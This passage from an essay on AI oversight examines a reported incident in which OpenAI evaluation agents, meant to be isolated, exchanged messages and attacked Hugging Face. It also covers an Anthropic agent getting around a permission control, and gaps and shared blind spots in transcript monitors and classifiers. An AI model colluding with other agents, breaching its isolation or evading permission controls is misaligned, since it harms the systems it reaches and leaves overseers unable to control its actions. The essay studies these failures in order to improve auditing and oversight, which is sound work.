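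OpenAI also found it hard to stop everything quickly. In the technical report, OpenAI says it had shut down all known workloads using the model family responsible by 23 July, four days after the alert, and then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It is building tools that will let responders halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without anyone's approval, which would automate the response as well as the monitoring. This makes sense for agents that can do damage in minutes, and an unnecessary pause usually wastes only time and money. But the shutdown system itself needs testing, and someone has to decide when the work may restart. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, after repairs that did not address how the agents communicated with one another, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

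### Too much for people to read

Laboratories argue that people could not do this monitoring by hand, and the investigation of the incident supports this claim. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

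One person reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would need nearly 200 hours, or about five working weeks. A small team could manage that, but the investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and they spent six days at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts came from a small part of one set of evaluations, and OpenAI later used AI to search millions of records of past runs.

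Reading a random sample doesn't solve the problem either. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would have to read 300,000 transcripts without finding a dangerous one to show that fewer than one in 100,000 are dangerous.

So the laboratories are right that AI has to do most of the reading, but this argument is a much weaker explanation of what went wrong in this case. An internal team saw the behaviour in May, responders investigated an alert in June, and others found a serious compromise of OpenAI's systems in early July. All three groups had found something worth attention among the mass of activity. The failures were in passing on the information and deciding what to do with it, which were still human jobs.

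*Keeping an Eye on AI* argues that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it, rather than expect it to happen incidentally. Perhaps nobody had assigned oversight to the team that noticed the agent in May. A laboratory that automates transcript reading still needs to decide who must act when a colleague mentions something odd.

### What the risk documents record

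The laboratories' internal risk registers are not public, so an outsider cannot know whether they list every failure in this section, with an owner and a test for each. An outside auditor has to work from what a laboratory publishes and look for equivalents of the terminal's new rows: a monitor that misses something, a monitor that doesn't cover something, and the loss of a person who used to notice problems.

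Anthropic publishes the most on this subject. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic issues Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk and explain how its safeguards fit together. The latest appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

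That rating is a kind of residual score, and the safeguards it takes into account include people. The table of contents of an Anthropic Risk Report lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes and security monitoring. It also lists "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage", which presumably means that employees notice when a model behaves strangely.

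Anthropic's decision to credit this informal safeguard in writing is unusual and useful, because job descriptions omit this kind of duty. But the company's staff now use auto mode by default in Claude Code. If they no longer approve individual actions, they may notice less, and the safeguard may be weaker than when Anthropic first counted it. The company could check by comparing the number of employee reports of odd behaviour per thousand sessions in each mode.

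The August report discloses gaps in monitoring coverage. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, says that offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use on sensitive computer clusters. In one incident, an agent got around a permission control, and Anthropic could not confirm part of its account because it had no monitoring record to check. The company says the controls it now has would very likely have blocked the action.

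The report also discloses a larger gap. The Next Web reports that contractors exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models, about 400,000 a day, during eleven months when the filters against biological weapons were off. As with the bank's missing trading data, the messages went unchecked, but that doesn't show that anyone misused the models.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the report is organised by type of risk and by threat. This suits a reader who wants to know how dangerous the models are, but is less convenient for an auditor who wants to find every conclusion that depends on the transcript monitor. The terminal's register similarly made it hard to find every row that depended on the watch officer.

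OpenAI's technical report covers one incident, so it isn't a full statement of the company's risks, but it contains much of what a good register row would. OpenAI identifies the missing coverage, calls for several overlapping but independent controls, and plans automated tests of whether its alarms work. It mostly makes promises about ownership, saying that it will specify which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour and clarify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it.

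The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against models that might undermine human control. It also acknowledged that further safeguards might be necessary once a model could reason effectively in ways that nobody can monitor. This is a useful trigger for review, but a laboratory would need a test to tell when a model had reached that point.

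| Failure | What the laboratories have published | What an auditor would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses a dangerous action | Miss rates for auto mode; how often Anthropic's offline monitors flag synthetic attacks | How many synthetic attacks does a person read and act on? |
| The monitor doesn't cover some of the work | Gaps at Anthropic; evaluations without transcript monitoring at OpenAI | What share of each kind of work does the monitor cover today? |
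| The monitor and the agent fail together | Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier; OpenAI calls for independent controls | How often does the monitor approve an action that the agent wrongly treated as acceptable? |
| People stop noticing | Anthropic counts informal monitoring by staff as a safeguard | What did staff report before auto mode, and what do they report now? |

When Anthropic described auto mode, its classifier ran on one Claude model and judged the actions of other Claude models. Related models tend to make related mistakes. Anthropic sensibly shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's arguments for them, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. This also avoids the situation Khullar and colleagues warned about, in which a model reviews its own actions in the same conversation. But it doesn't remove any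 blind spots the two models share from their training.

A laboratory could measure that blind spot by running monitors from different developers on the same dangerous actions and counting the actions they all miss. Confidentiality makes this difficult, since the laboratory would have to show its internal transcripts to a competitor's model, but it could start with synthetic transcripts.

Auto mode became the default for many customers on the day Anthropic published its August report, a month after the period the report covers. The change may not belong in the report, which concerns catastrophic risks rather than harms like a deleted database. But somebody inside the company should have asked whether any rating relied on users reading those requests.

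### Who checks the laboratories

Much of this information comes from the companies themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In a document about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it also removes details from the public versions if they could help someone misuse a model or are commercially sensitive. It says it shows the full text to an internal Stress-Testing Team, technical employees and some outside reviewers.

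METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and Anthropic supplied unpublished internal evidence for it. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and METR announced the results in March 2026. An attack by a motivated outsider is a much better test of a monitor than a description of how it works.

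The Hugging Face investigation shows how much such a review can depend on the company's terms. OpenAI chose the period in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The review excluded the agents' earlier behaviour during training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's plans to prevent another incident.

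METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but its task did not include finding out why the May sighting never reached the people who needed it. That question matters more to anyone interested in human safety roles, and only OpenAI has published an answer.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also says that it wanted to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. A financial auditor would find this relationship uncomfortable, but without it there might currently be no outside investigation at all.

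METR has asked AI companies to keep a log of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A log would also help show how common a failure is, which accidents alone can't do, because it would include minor incidents that did no harm.

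Outside reviewers are temporary, so Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has argued for a permanent team inside each company. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* proposes a group, the third line in the three lines model, that continually assesses whether the company's risk management works, reports directly to the board and stays independent of senior management. The team could give the board a more accurate view of risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that it would add friction and cost, that its value depends on who works in it, and that there is little evidence so far of its benefits in practice.

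Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) also assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to provide assurance to the board or another independent body that their processes for assessing and reducing serious risks are adequate. The Code largely lets each company choose its audits.

OpenAI already has two bodies that oversee safety. The safety leaders in its Safety Advisory Group assess models and safeguards and advise management, which is second-line work. According to OpenAI, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. Neither description includes the routine testing that an internal auditor does. An auditor could interview the team that saw the agent in May and follow its report from one inbox to the next. The auditor could also plant a synthetic attack in an evaluation at three in the morning, without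 warning the people on call, and measure how long they take to stop the run.
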